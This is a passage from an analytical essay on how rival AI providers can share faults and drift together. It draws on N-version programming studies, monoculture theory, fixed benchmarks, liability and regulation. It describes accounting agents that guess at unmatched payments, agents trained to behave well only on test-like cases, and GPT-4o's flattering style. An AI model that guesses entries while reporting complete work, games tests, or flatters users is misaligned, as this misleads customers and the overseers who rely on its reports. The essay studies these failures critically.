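The best open-weight models are too large for most customers to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report in which the listed setup for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a common capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A customer that runs its own model also becomes responsible for security, updates and legal compliance, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains, and this raises the switching cost.

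A small firm could instead rent an open model from a hosting company. Several hosts can offer the same model, so the firm would not depend on any one of them. This is probably the most practical fixed alternative today, but newer models may be less open. According to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese site @IT, the research firm RedMonk found that Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. RedMonk also found that developers are generally waiting longer to release weights after announcing a model.

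### Building systems differently on purpose

Customers would also have a steadier alternative if at least one provider built its systems differently enough to avoid the shared drift. Software engineers have tried a similar approach, called *N-version programming*, to protect against programming errors. Separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

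*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it qualified. In a million further tests, six versions never failed and every other version succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

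The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. The students had misunderstood the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these.

AI systems make some of the same mistakes when given the same task. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment using 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric error, even when different companies' agents had written them in different programming languages.

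Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the programs in a group make.

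The benefit was also limited in a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different companies' models therefore helps, but many shared mistakes remain.

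*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains theoretically which shared mistakes retraining can remove. It analyzes how likely several models trained on the same dataset are to all get the same case wrong. A model may fail because of chance events in its training, or because the dataset lacks the information needed to learn the right answer.

Retraining on the same data helps against chance failures. Suppose a single model gets a case wrong 10% of the time, and replacing its dataset with another of the same kind would change its answer at most 1% of the time. By the paper's theorem, for at least 90% of possible datasets, the chance that five separately trained models all get the case wrong is at most (2 × 0.1 + √0.01)⁵, or about 0.24%.

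Retraining can't fill a gap in the data. If one payment in 1,000 is of an unusual type, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on that sample may then get such payments wrong. Reducing the chance of a gap to 1% would take about 4,600 payments. Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case only more data can solve this kind of problem, no matter how many models one trains.

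Products built on the same base model are also more likely to fail together. Suppose half of all base models give a product a 30% chance of error on some case, and the other half give it a 10% chance. Five products on separate base models would all fail about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 0.12% if they shared one.

These studies compare systems at a single date, so they don't show whether different methods would prevent shared drift, but they do suggest which differences matter. If every company's graders prefer complete ledgers, retraining with a new random start will produce another agent that guesses. To avoid this, a provider would need its own bookkeepers to write and grade examples, and perhaps its own base model. Knight and Leveson suggested identifying the faults that versions tend to share and changing the design to avoid them, as hardware engineers do. A provider could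 do that for guessed payments, but not for a fault nobody has identified.

Such a provider would also have to stay different from its rivals. It would cost more to run than a rival that used common graders or copied answers, and customers might prefer a provider that guesses to one that asks them questions. It could survive if some customers, perhaps hospitals or tax authorities, would pay more for careful bookkeeping.

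### Tests that stay the same

A developer can limit the decline by testing every new model against a fixed standard and correcting part of the shortfall before release. The unmatched payments in the proposed panel study could serve as the test. If each generation's training adds 2 to the loss and the developer then removes half of the total loss, the released models have losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never exceeding 2.

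The standard has to stay fixed. A developer that only tries to match its best rival will not correct a fault they share, because the common drift cancels out of that comparison, as it does from the relative limit. If the standard slips by 1 per generation, perhaps because an AI grader gradually accepts more guesses, the loss will eventually rise by 1 per generation too.

Public tests of ability change often, partly because models become too capable for them. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis switched its Intelligence Index to a different set of tests in September 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a single earlier version of that index to models of every date. But models from 2023 score so low on today's hard questions that their ranking is unreliable. Tests of conduct may last longer, because even a weak model can ask about a payment it can't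 match.

A fixed test limits only the faults it measures. If half of the drift in the example shows up on the test, that half will level off at a loss of 1 while the other half adds 1 every generation. Developers may also train for the test, so that the agent asks about payments that look like test questions and guesses at the rest. New private examples of the same kind would help detect this.

Testing might make rival systems more alike. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they considered was that ordinary testing catches individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, careful testing would leave every provider with fewer faults, but its rivals would share a larger proportion of them.

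### Complaints, liability and regulation

Customers can complain even when no rival is better, as Hirschman pointed out, but they complain about what they dislike, which may not be what harms them. In April 2025, complaints made OpenAI withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and complaints from paying customers brought it back within 24 hours. Many of them had become attached to a style that OpenAI had called "overly flattering", according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

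Complaints therefore moved OpenAI away from flattery in April and back towards it in August. The August complaints also had other causes. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that some customers needed more time to move creative work to the new model. The company also said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Legal liability could make a provider pay for losses that customers don't complain about. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers who each lost 20 to guessed entries, refunding the 50 who complained was cheaper than a repair costing 5,000. If the provider had to pay half of every customer's loss, it would owe 10,000 and would save money by making the repair. The amount owed would also grow with the loss, regardless of what rival providers did, so this kind of liability would be a restoring force.

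Liability would depend on someone finding the losses. If only the same 50 customers made claims, the provider would owe 500 and have no reason to repair anything. Regular audits could uncover more of the guessed entries. The legal standard also matters, because if courts asked only whether a provider had been as careful as its competitors, a fault common to all of them would look like normal practice.

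A regulator could require every accounting agent to leave an unmatched payment open until a person approves the entry. Because the rule would apply to all providers, an agent that asked questions would no longer lose customers to one that guessed. If the fine were charged for each guessed entry rather than as a fixed annual amount, a provider would pay more as its agent guessed more.

Rules can also come too late or encourage the wrong behaviour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, and that companies enriched by AI may use their wealth to influence policy. A bad rule would affect every provider at once. For instance, if a regulator penalised incomplete ledgers, all the agents would have a reason to guess at missing entries, and the rule itself would cause common drift.

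### Doing without AI

The option of doing without AI sets the absolute limit only while people can still do the work and the principal can survive against competitors that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both conditions could fail. Companies that insist on close human oversight could become uncompetitive, and people may stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make AI necessary sooner. If competition and a shortage of bookkeepers reduced the non-AI option in the earlier example from 40 to 20, the absolute limit would rise from 60 to 80 without any improvement in the AI systems. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of lost skills. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Customers also have some control over the erosion. The forty-person firm could pay a bookkeeper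 to close one month's books by hand each year, which would keep a person familiar with its accounts and show how many payments its agent had guessed.
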